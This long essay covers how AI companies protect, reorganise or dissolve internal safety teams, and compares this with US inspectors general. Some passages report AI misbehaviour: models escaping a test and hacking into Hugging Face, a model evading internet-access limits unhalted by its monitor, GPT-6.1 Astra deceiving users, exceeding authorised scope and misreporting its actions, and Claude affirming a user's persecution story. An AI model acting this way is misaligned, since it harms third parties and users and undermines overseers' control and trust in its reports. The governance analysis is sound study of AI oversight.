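# Structural independence for internal AI safety research teams and what protects it

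## Internal safety teams and what makes one independent

Most large AI companies employ people to study or assess the risks of their own models, such as help with building weapons or a tendency to deceive users. A group of these employees is called an internal safety team. A societal impacts team studies how the company's products affect users, work and society. Either team may reach conclusions that count against a product the company is about to sell. Structural independence protects these teams through rules on appointment, dismissal, reporting, money and publication, so that they don't depend on a manager's goodwill.

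### What the teams do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has several such teams. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes an alignment team that works to understand the risks of models and keep future ones honest and harmless, a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests systems to learn the full extent of their capabilities, and a societal impacts team that studies how AI affects people. In March 2026 the company brought the red team, the societal impacts team and its economists together in a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic says the Institute's advantage is access to information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have.

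Anthropic's societal impacts team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000 when Field (2025) profiled it for The Verge in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Field found no direct counterpart at OpenAI or Meta. The team's founder, Deep Ganguli, described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise. The team built Clio, a tool that sorts users' conversations into topics while protecting their privacy. Using Clio, team members and colleagues from the safeguards team found a network of bots that Anthropic's detection software had missed. The bots were using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam. The researchers published the result, and the company tightened its monitoring.

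That was embarrassing and fairly easy to fix. A finding from January 2026 concerns the product more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values. In some conversations Claude confirmed a user's elaborate persecution story. In others it wrote romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and the user appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, distortion of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

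Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential drew more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. They also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer and that developers use as a reward signal in training. Even a model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes picked the more disempowering reply. If that pattern holds, making Claude safer in this respect would be expensive, because it means training Claude away from answers that customers like while competitors remain free to keep them.

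Sharma and colleagues do not put a price on this. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users did afterwards, and they acknowledge that the ratings may reflect people's real wish to defer. Still, a product manager with a growth target would not have commissioned this study. It was published under Anthropic's name, which counts in the company's favour.

### Three jobs with different needs

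The term "the safety team" conflates research, the assessment of a particular model before release, and the decision whether to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for the most severe risks, separates at least the last two on paper. Under the April 2025 version, staff run a set of evaluations on each covered model and report the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to the same procedure.

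Research has no launch date, and it is valuable because researchers can ask questions nobody in the product line would ask. To do this, they need some say over their topics, steady access to data and a way to publish. They do not need power over releases. A mistaken paper does limited damage as long as other people can read and dispute it. Management has fair reasons to set an overall budget or withhold details that would help an attacker. The danger to research builds slowly, as when a question goes unfunded or a draft sits in review until its author gives up.

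Assessment is narrower and comes with a deadline. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety report on a flagship model, covers whether the model can be tricked into breaking its rules, whether it deceives users, whether it obeys restrictions, and how well overseers can monitor it. It also covers tests by outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Everyone waiting for the launch knows the date and roughly what a delay would cost, and few people outside the company can repeat the tests beforehand. Assessors therefore need the strongest protection. People who gain from the launch should not be able to rewrite a finding, dismiss the person who made it or keep it from the board.

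Two cases from 2026 show how much an assessment can affect a model's development and release. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before the planned launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within the scope the user had authorised and one about reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive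 Than Predecessor'*.

So an internal assessment can stop a flagship product at a company where the chief executive makes the final decision. But management accepted the finding in both cases. Protection matters when management does not accept a finding, and neither case provides much evidence about that situation.

Whoever makes the release decision has to weigh safety against benefits to users, revenue and the company's other obligations, and has to answer for the result, so that person cannot be independent of the company. Handing the decision to the safety assessors would also spoil the assessment, because people who hold a veto start to bargain over their findings. The decision needs a check from above, by people who see the unedited assessment and can overrule the executive. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says that the board's Safety and Security Committee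 can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a legal duty for OpenAI's directors when they allowed the company to restructure. The *Sept. 2026 update* (2026) from the campaign group Not For Private Gain says that, on safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

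### The conflict of interest

The basic difficulty is easy to state. The company pays for the work, owns the data and bears the cost of bad news.

Field reports that researchers' salaries often run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, plus stock options that may be worth millions. A researcher whose finding delays a launch may therefore be reducing their own wealth and their colleagues'. Because the company owns the data, outsiders who doubt a result, or suspect that the company is withholding a worse one, usually cannot check. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, could have run the study of 1.5 million private conversations without the company's consent. The public also benefits from a warning, while the company loses sales or time.

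An executive who moves two researchers from a study of emotional dependence to a customer's urgent problem may be acting in good faith and for excellent reasons, but the study still does not get done. Companies and their safety researchers also come into open conflict. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, after they had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

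Independence of judgement means that a researcher reads the evidence honestly whatever the employer hopes to hear, while structural independence depends on the post the researcher holds. Field's profile contains a good deal of testimony about independence of judgement. "I've never felt not supported by our executive or leadership team," Ganguli told her. When recruits worried that they would be freer to publish unwelcome results at a university, he told them that Anthropic had so far let his team publish such results. There is no reason to doubt him, but his account describes how managers have behaved, and Field also notes that the team's work is subject to the company's approval.

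Structural protection and personal independence do not always occur together. Under at-will employment, the usual American rule, an employer may dismiss someone at any time for any reason that is not unlawful, so a fearless researcher may lose the job the first time they speak up. A well-protected official may still be timid, or too fond of the people under review. Rules cannot give people good judgement, but they can keep those who have it in their jobs after they have annoyed someone. Outsiders can also read the rules, whereas they cannot directly examine a researcher's character.

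### Older offices with the same problem

Other organisations have long employed people to report on their own employer.

An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who audits and investigates that agency. The inspector reports to both the agency's head and Congress, so the findings reach someone the agency does not control.

An ombudsman investigates complaints about an organisation and recommends remedies. The office usually cannot impose those remedies, and depends on access to files and on the embarrassment a published report can cause.

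An internal audit unit checks an organisation's own controls, such as the approval of payments. It answers to the board for its findings, even though the company it audits pays its staff.

### Caputo's proposal

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, was the fullest early attempt to apply such protections to AI companies. It used a different model, the independent agencies of the US government. The article starts with the failed attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, concluded that a watchful board is necessary but not sufficient, and that a company also needs protected people at lower levels because the board has only the information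 that reaches it.

At OpenAI, he argued, the board got the information it needed to check the chief executive from groups that the chief executive controlled. Management appointed the advisory group that received the risk assessments. If the Preparedness Team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, saw a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

Caputo proposed three changes. First, members of both groups would get removal protection. In government this usually means for-cause removal, which allows dismissal only for listed reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Second, the board would ratify appointments, whereas previously management only had to consult it. Third, the company would set aside money that did not depend on its continued growth, so that staff could oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods. His main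 model was the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms with for-cause protection and whose funds come from interest on securities instead of from Congress.

OpenAI did not adopt the second change. Its 2025 framework leaves appointments to management, for one year at a time.

Caputo acknowledged that protected teams add friction, slow decisions, and use money that could otherwise go towards delivering the benefits of AI. American courts had been turning against independent agencies on much the same grounds. He also wrote that outside regulation would still be necessary, and that even good institutions might fail, as the OpenAI board had. He answered the complaint about friction by arguing that insulating people who work for the general good is easier to justify in an AI company than in government. Shielding officials from a president weakens democratic control, because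 the president at least serves the public, whereas a company's profit motive diverges from the general good.

That answer is persuasive, but it leaves out where the protection comes from. Congress wrote the rules for the agencies, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. In a company, the body that grants the protection is often the one that later wants to remove it. Board ratification helps only while the board is willing to resist, and in 2023 the directors who resisted lost their seats.

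The model has since weakened. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission, another of Caputo's examples, and opened the way for presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The ruling concerns presidential power and does not stop a private company from giving its staff the same protection by contract. Caputo's example inside OpenAI, the Preparedness Team, is also in doubt. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

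### What to ask of each protection

Caputo's three changes cover part of the ground. A full set of protections would include:

- terms of office and rules on dismissal;
- the reporting line, meaning the person or body that sets a team's work, judges its performance and receives its findings;
- the budget, and the computing power without which nobody can test a large model;
- a publication right, which entitles researchers to publish within set limits even if management objects;
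- channels for complaints inside the company;
- legal protection against retaliation, that is, dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern.

Each item can be judged by who can undo it, how fast, and with what consequences. If a promise that researchers may publish is in a staff handbook, an executive can withdraw it in an afternoon, and outsiders may never know. If it is in the researcher's contract, the company can still break it, but risks a lawsuit and damages. If it is in the company's charter, changing it normally takes votes by the board and the shareholders, some of whom may ask why. The company cannot change a statute, but a legislature can repeal it and, as the FTC's commissioners learned, a court can strike it down in a day.

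## How AI companies have closed, absorbed or reorganised safety teams

Between 2022 and 2026, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each broke up or restructured at least one team that studied the harms of the company's own AI. In most cases the company dismissed few or none of the team's members. Instead, it reassigned them, gave them a new boss, or did not replace the person who had led them. Making researchers hard to dismiss would therefore have prevented few of these changes.

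### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta, 2022 and 2023

Twitter's machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, a small group led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, studied the company's own algorithms and published the results. In 2021 it reported that Twitter's photo-cropping tool slightly favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company largely stopped using the tool. Later that year it published evidence that the home timeline amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it examined. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. About a week later he laid off roughly half the workforce, including all but one member of the ethics team, and said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter did not announce a replacement for the team.

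The Twitter layoffs covered half the company and do not appear to have been a response to any finding, unlike Google's 2020 dispute with its researcher Timnit Gebru, which concerned a particular paper. Still, Twitter's old management had let the team publish embarrassing work, and that tolerance ended about a week after the company changed owners.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote, to products. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the remaining members to other parts of the company, leaving about seven. John Montgomery, the vice president who explained the change to staff, said the company's leaders were pressing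 hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined and said the team was evolving rather than going away. Five months after the move, Microsoft eliminated the remaining jobs during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and central office. That may well be true, but a larger total does not show whether anyone still did this team's work. In 2022, for example, the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could harm the artists whose styles it imitated, and proposed blocking the names of living artists. According to Platformer's sources, Microsoft began testing the product in several countries without adopting the proposal. Microsoft said it had changed the product in response to the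 memo.

Meta's Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, looked for problems in how the company trained its models, such as data that left out some groups of people. Meta broke up the team in November 2023, moving most members to its generative AI product group and others to its AI infrastructure group. A spokesperson said the change would help the company meet its future needs and that the staff would continue to support responsible AI across Meta. Business Insider had already reported that layoffs earlier that year had greatly reduced the team. The team had also had little autonomy, because its proposals required long negotiations with other departments.

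### OpenAI, 2024 to early 2026

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, and the company promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Both men resigned in May 2024, within hours of each other. OpenAI dissolved the team "almost instantly", as an article in Lawfare put it, and said it was integrating the members into its wider research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over scientific leadership of alignment work, but left for Anthropic in August.

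Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's public complaint in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The Lawfare article quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was short of computing power. The article concludes that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than the evidence, because a team that loses both its heads in a day is in trouble at any company. But OpenAI could have appointed new heads and kept the team, as a company would if its head of sales resigned.

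Researchers kept leaving through the summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, had left by August. By his estimate, about 16 people remained out of about 30. He thought they had given up one by one.

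The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving to work more freely outside the company, and that OpenAI would spread the team among other groups. The team's economists moved under the company's chief economist, and some of its projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards and wrote that she had "been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", according to Futurism.

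Mission Alignment had six or seven members, who were supposed to help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI absorbed the team into other groups in February 2026, 16 months after founding it. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) describes this as erasing the team's mandate, while OpenAI called it a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. OpenAI gave the team's head, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, and he left in July. Part of AGI Readiness's work had passed to Mission Alignment and then moved with its members to other groups, so an outsider can hardly tell whether anyone still does it.

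Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given his own account of why safety researchers left. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of the traditional work on AI safety. The candid remark suggests a disagreement about how to do safety work more than a plan to silence anyone. Structural independence is meant to protect a team from this kind of disagreement, since it shouldn't need the chief executive to share its taste in research.

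### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced the departure of Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems since 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the new arrangement, which Wired first reported. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

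The change made one executive responsible for both improving and checking models. This could speed up repairs, since Glaese can tell a training team to fix what a safety team has found. Glaese could also settle disputes between the two teams before the chief executive or the board hears of them.

A second change followed at the end of the month, and the parties still describe it differently. The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, weeks after some of the company's models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's summary of the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work by subject, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI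 called this streamlining ahead of its initial public offering.

On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and that all of them reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

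In both accounts, different leaders within existing teams are in charge of different subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. That matters less than whether anyone below Jain has the time and the duty to combine the separate findings into one judgement about a model, which neither account settles.

Events in September favour OpenAI to some extent. It was Jain who explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model with two problems, deception and overstepping its authority. Neither falls neatly under any of the three subjects on the spokesperson's list, so somebody was still looking beyond those subjects, and management still acted on what they found.

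### Four methods

A company can end or weaken a safety team's work in at least four ways. It can close the team and cut the jobs, move the members to other groups, put the team under a different boss, or fail to replace leaders who leave. Several of the cases combine two of these.

| Team | Method | Dismissals in the break-up |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine learning ethics (2022) | Closure | All but one member |
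| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (2022–23) | Dispersal, then closure | About seven |
| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Dispersal | Few known; layoffs came earlier |
| OpenAI, Superalignment (2024) | Loss of leaders, then dispersal | None known |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (2024) | Loss of leader, then dispersal | None known |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (2026) | Dispersal | None known |
| OpenAI, safety systems (July 2026) | Change of boss, loss of leader | None known |
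| OpenAI, Preparedness (July 2026) | Dispersal, which OpenAI disputes | None known |

A rule allowing removal only for cause could have applied in the first two cases, but it might have failed even there, because contracts with such a rule often make an exception for general layoffs. It would not have protected the 20 or so people whom Microsoft moved out of Ethics and Society over two years, or the members of Mission Alignment. A researcher who moves to a product team keeps their salary and stock options, and may even get a promotion, but their safety work can still stop.

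A rule that covers the dispersal of a safety team has to protect the team and its task as well as individual staff. A company could promise not to abolish a safety team, merge it or take away its remit until the board has voted and the company has published its reasons and said who will take over each part of the work. OpenAI could still have dissolved AGI Readiness under such a rule, but it would have had to name an owner for every project.

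A change of boss is harder to detect, because the team may keep its name, staff and budget. Nobody outside OpenAI would have known about Glaese's new role without a leaked memo. Resignations are even harder to guard against, since no rule could have made Sutskever or Leike stay, and a company would be right to resist a rule that forced people to stay. But it can commit to filling a vacant post within a set time and keeping the team together until then.

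These cases are a poor sample. News coverage misses safety teams that keep their staff and remit for years, as well as companies that never set up a team. Five of the eight cases also come from OpenAI, which reorganises unusually often and gets an unusual amount of press attention. The list therefore can't show how often companies close safety teams, or that AI companies treat them worse than other small departments, which technology companies also reorganise often. Some changes of boss may even strengthen a team, as may have happened when Anthropic put three of its own teams under a co-founder in March 2026.

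No one measured the quality of the safety work before and after these changes. The departing researchers believe that it suffered, the companies say that it continued or grew, and both have a stake in which account is accepted. The cases show that companies can close, absorb or reorganise safety teams quickly and mostly without dismissing anyone, and that outsiders usually learn about it from journalists.

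### Embedded staff and the whole picture

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all made a similar argument in their defence, that safety staff do more good inside development teams. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because a separate team has real weaknesses.

One weakness of a separate safety team is that it learns about design choices late. Engineers choose the training data, rewards and default settings months before anyone writes an assessment, and by then those choices are hard to change. A safety researcher who sits with the engineers hears about them while they are still easy to reverse. The other weakness is limited influence. Meta's Responsible AI team had to negotiate at length over each proposal, according to Business Insider. Microsoft's ethics team could write a memo about living artists but could not change the product. An embedded colleague whom the engineers knew and trusted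 might have achieved more by talking to them informally.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies break up safety teams only to embed their members in product work. Its members already worked closely with product designers, and their main job was translating principles into design, so a company that only wanted embedding would have had reason to copy the team. Microsoft dispersed it at a time when its leaders wanted speed.

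Constantin gives the usual reply to the argument for embedding, saying of Preparedness that "no single team now holds the whole picture." Some risks only become visible when someone puts several findings together. Suppose one group finds that a model is good at breaking into computers, another that it sometimes ignores the limits of a task, and a third that the test environment has a weak point. Each group may think its own finding is manageable, but together the findings describe something close to what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI has itself moved towards this view. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, it says that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Such evidence spans several subjects, so dividing the work by subject makes it harder to assemble.

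Jain may have the full picture, as OpenAI can argue, but that knowledge then depends on one person, in a post that changed hands in July, whose superior is also responsible for research. A central team would have spread the knowledge over several people, some of whom would have remained after a departure.

Embedding a safety specialist in a product group also makes them depend on that group's manager for reviews, pay and interesting work, and the manager usually has a launch date to meet. Even if nobody threatens them, after a year or two of urgent requests the specialist may have become a product engineer.

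On balance, the argument for embedding is a good one for placing researchers with engineers, but a much weaker one for abolishing the central team. A separate unit can still hire the embedded researchers, judge their performance and write the combined assessment. This costs more and will annoy some product managers, but embedding and a central team do not otherwise conflict, and none of the three companies has publicly explained why it could not have both.

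### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. News had just broken that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety staff, a dispute covered by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay and the reaction to it.

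Robinson thinks that rules and new laws do not reach the main problem, which is culture. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". The company calls this iterative deployment. It releases a model, finds out what goes wrong and fixes it. Robinson argues that this method guarantees regular failures, and that the failures grow with the models. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and a later episode, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which a model in training got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as its designers had intended.

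Robinson also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano wrote that fast progress carried a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the near future. Robinson reasons that if Christiano is right, the period of learning from mistakes has to end, because there may be no second attempt after a mistake of this kind.

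He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models. 爱范儿 reports that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

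Many readers were unimpressed. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, some complained that this was yet another resignation letter from someone whose stock options had already paid out, and others suspected it was publicity for OpenAI's share sale. One reader proposed that every such essay state how much stock the writer holds and has sold. That is a reasonable request, but the disclosure wouldn't show whether the monitoring system failed to shut down the model. Robinson's defenders replied that people without money in America seldom dare to speak, so ignoring the rich would leave very few witnesses.

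Robinson's claim about culture is the more serious challenge because he wrote the rules. He told NPR that "the culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). If a company can have a detailed framework and still be careless, protected posts and guaranteed budgets may fall short too.

Protected staff might also be careless, but carelessness under the Preparedness Framework is weak evidence of that. The framework sets out what staff must test and who decides on a release, but it gives the testers no job security, no budget of their own and no right to publish. Robinson's own remedy, redundancy, is also largely structural. A second safeguard works even when the people in charge of the first were tired, rushed or overconfident, but somebody has to insist on funding it every year in which nothing goes wrong.

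Culture also depends on who stays. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. In just over two years OpenAI had lost both heads of Superalignment, the heads of AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and safety systems, and then the main author of its safety rulebook. As far as is publicly known, it dismissed none of them.

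## What removal protections did for US inspectors general

Companies have dismissed individual AI safety researchers, as OpenAI did in October 2026, and the usual proposal is a written rule on when and how they may do so. Such a rule would have saved few of the safety teams that companies broke up between 2022 and 2026. American inspectors general have worked under a similar rule since 1978. Congress tightened it twice, a president ignored it in January 2025, and a federal judge ruled on the consequences that September. This unusually full record gives reason to doubt that a notice requirement alone will keep a critic in the job.

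### The Inspector General Act

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, a few years after the Watergate scandal. Garvey (2021), in *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, counted more than 70 inspectors general under the Act. Garvey, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, traces the design to senators' worry that officials do not always come forward with evidence against their own programmes. The senators therefore wanted an outsider with no stake in those programmes.

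The Act protects inspectors in several ways besides the rule on removal. The president appoints inspectors at the large departments with the Senate's consent, and must choose them for their integrity, regardless of their politics. At smaller bodies, the agency's head appoints them. The agency's head supervises the inspector but, with some exceptions, cannot stop an audit or investigation. Inspectors have a right to see the agency's records. The agency's head may add comments to their reports to Congress but may not change the reports themselves. Inspectors cannot order the agency to do anything, much like a safety assessor who tests a model and leaves the decision on its release to someone else.

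Inspectors general had little protection against removal from the start. A president could remove one for any reason and only had to tell Congress what the reason was. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), this procedure falls between unrestricted removal and for-cause removal. There was a case for this compromise, since a government may fairly want to be able to remove a bad inspector.

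### Thirty days' notice, with reasons

On the day he took office in January 1981, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general. Members of both parties objected, and the dispute died down only after he renominated five of them. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House subcommittee concerned, said that the offices' work had suffered. He thought the impression that inspectors general were ordinary political appointees, who leave with each change of government, had done much more serious damage. For more than four decades afterwards, new presidents kept the inspectors general they inherited. Congress had not changed the Act, so custom and the prospect of another dispute protected the inspectors general in those years.

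In 2008 Congress gave the custom some legal support by requiring the president to send both houses the reasons for removing an inspector general at least 30 days beforehand. This gave Congress time to find out whether the president was trying to end an investigation, and gave the office time to hand over its open cases in an orderly way.

Donald Trump technically complied with this rule in 2020 when he removed the inspectors general of the State Department and the intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, he gave notice in each case, but his only stated reason was that he no longer had confidence in the official. A bipartisan group of senators replied that lost confidence, without further explanation, was not enough. Trump also replaced two acting inspectors general, whom the notice requirement did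 not clearly cover. The new acting inspector general at the Transportation Department kept his job running the department's pipeline safety agency, which made him responsible for investigating his own work.

Congress tightened the rule again in 2022, requiring the president to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal. The law now also restricts two ways around the 30-day notice period. The president cannot put the inspector general on leave during that period without a specific finding that he or she may be a threat. And if the president wants someone other than the inspector's deputy to take over temporarily, he or she must choose someone who already works in an inspector general's office and must also give Congress 30 days' notice.

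Joe Biden removed Martin Dickman, the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general, under the new wording in 2024. Biden's notice described a misconduct investigation involving Dickman and gave more detail than earlier notices, but Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, called it inadequate. The rule worked roughly as intended, in that a president explained himself and a senator disputed the explanation in public. But the Act gave Grassley no way to stop the removal.

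### The emails of 24 January 2025

Four days after his second inauguration, Trump dismissed most of the government's senior inspectors general in one evening. Each received the same two-sentence White House email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice of the dismissals and no reasons for them.

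Sources differ on how many inspectors general were fired. The Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonprofit that studies the federal government, counts 16, while Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* gives 17. A letter to the president from Senators Grassley, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat, refers to 18 offices. TribLive reports that only two inspectors general in the Cabinet departments kept their jobs.

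The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". Grassley and Durbin asked for the missing notice and reasons. Mike Ware, who chaired the inspectors general's council and was one of those dismissed, replied to the White House the same day that he did not think the emails were legally sufficient to dismiss anyone.

On 12 February, eight of the inspectors general sued. They came from the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and from the Small Business Administration. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, let them return to work and award them back pay.

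Government lawyers replied that the president could remove an inspector general without showing cause or waiting 30 days after telling Congress. The wording of the Act partly supports that argument. One sentence allows the president to remove an inspector general and sets no conditions. The next requires the president to write to Congress beforehand, but does not make a removal void if the president fails to do so. The government also argued that any such limit would be unconstitutional. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025). He argued that the Constitution makes removal at will the overwhelming default and that the narrow exceptions do not cover inspectors general.

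### Judge Reyes's ruling

The case went to Judge Ana Reyes in Washington. At a ten-minute hearing two days after the suit began, she refused to issue an emergency order and threatened the inspectors' lawyers with penalties if they did not withdraw the request, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*. She heard full argument in March and ruled on 24 September 2025. By then Trump had nominated successors for four of the eight offices.

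Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law. The Act required notice and a detailed rationale, and he had supplied neither.

The judge then had to decide on a remedy. The eight inspectors general wanted an injunction returning them to office. A judge may grant one only to people who would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which roughly means harm that money cannot make good later. The outcome therefore depended on how the president's breach had harmed them.

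The president may dismiss an inspector general for any reason, so the eight had at most a right to stay in office until Congress had been given 30 days' notice. If Trump had obeyed the Act, they would still have been out of office by late February. They therefore lost about a month of work because of the breach, and Reyes held that this loss "is not irreparable harm" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025).

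Reinstatement would also have achieved little, because Trump could have sent Congress a proper notice the next morning and dismissed all eight again a month later. The Senate had already confirmed some of their successors, which would have complicated any return, as FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* notes.

Reyes did not decide whether the Act's limits on the president were constitutional or whether the eight should get back pay. The Supreme Court was about to hear a case on the president's power to remove officials, and she described the precedents that limit that power as standing "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She praised the eight at length and wrote that they "deserved better from their government".

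Reyes applied the law on injunctions conventionally, but she did not count all the harm the breach caused. The notice requirement exists mainly to give Congress a month to protect open investigations. Congress lost that month and was not a party to the case, although 29 Democratic senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors (Law360, *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*). Trump also might not have been able to repeat the dismissals so easily. He would have needed detailed reasons for each person, and his administration, which had given one phrase for all of them, might have found such reasons hard to write or embarrassing to publish.

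The case is unfinished. Reyes paused it until the Supreme Court had ruled, which took another nine months. On 20 July 2026 she told both sides to prepare motions for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial, and to arrange a conference for late August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, whose record runs to July 2026, lists no relief for the eight. The remaining dispute is mostly about money, though it may also settle whether Congress can make a president give notice at all.

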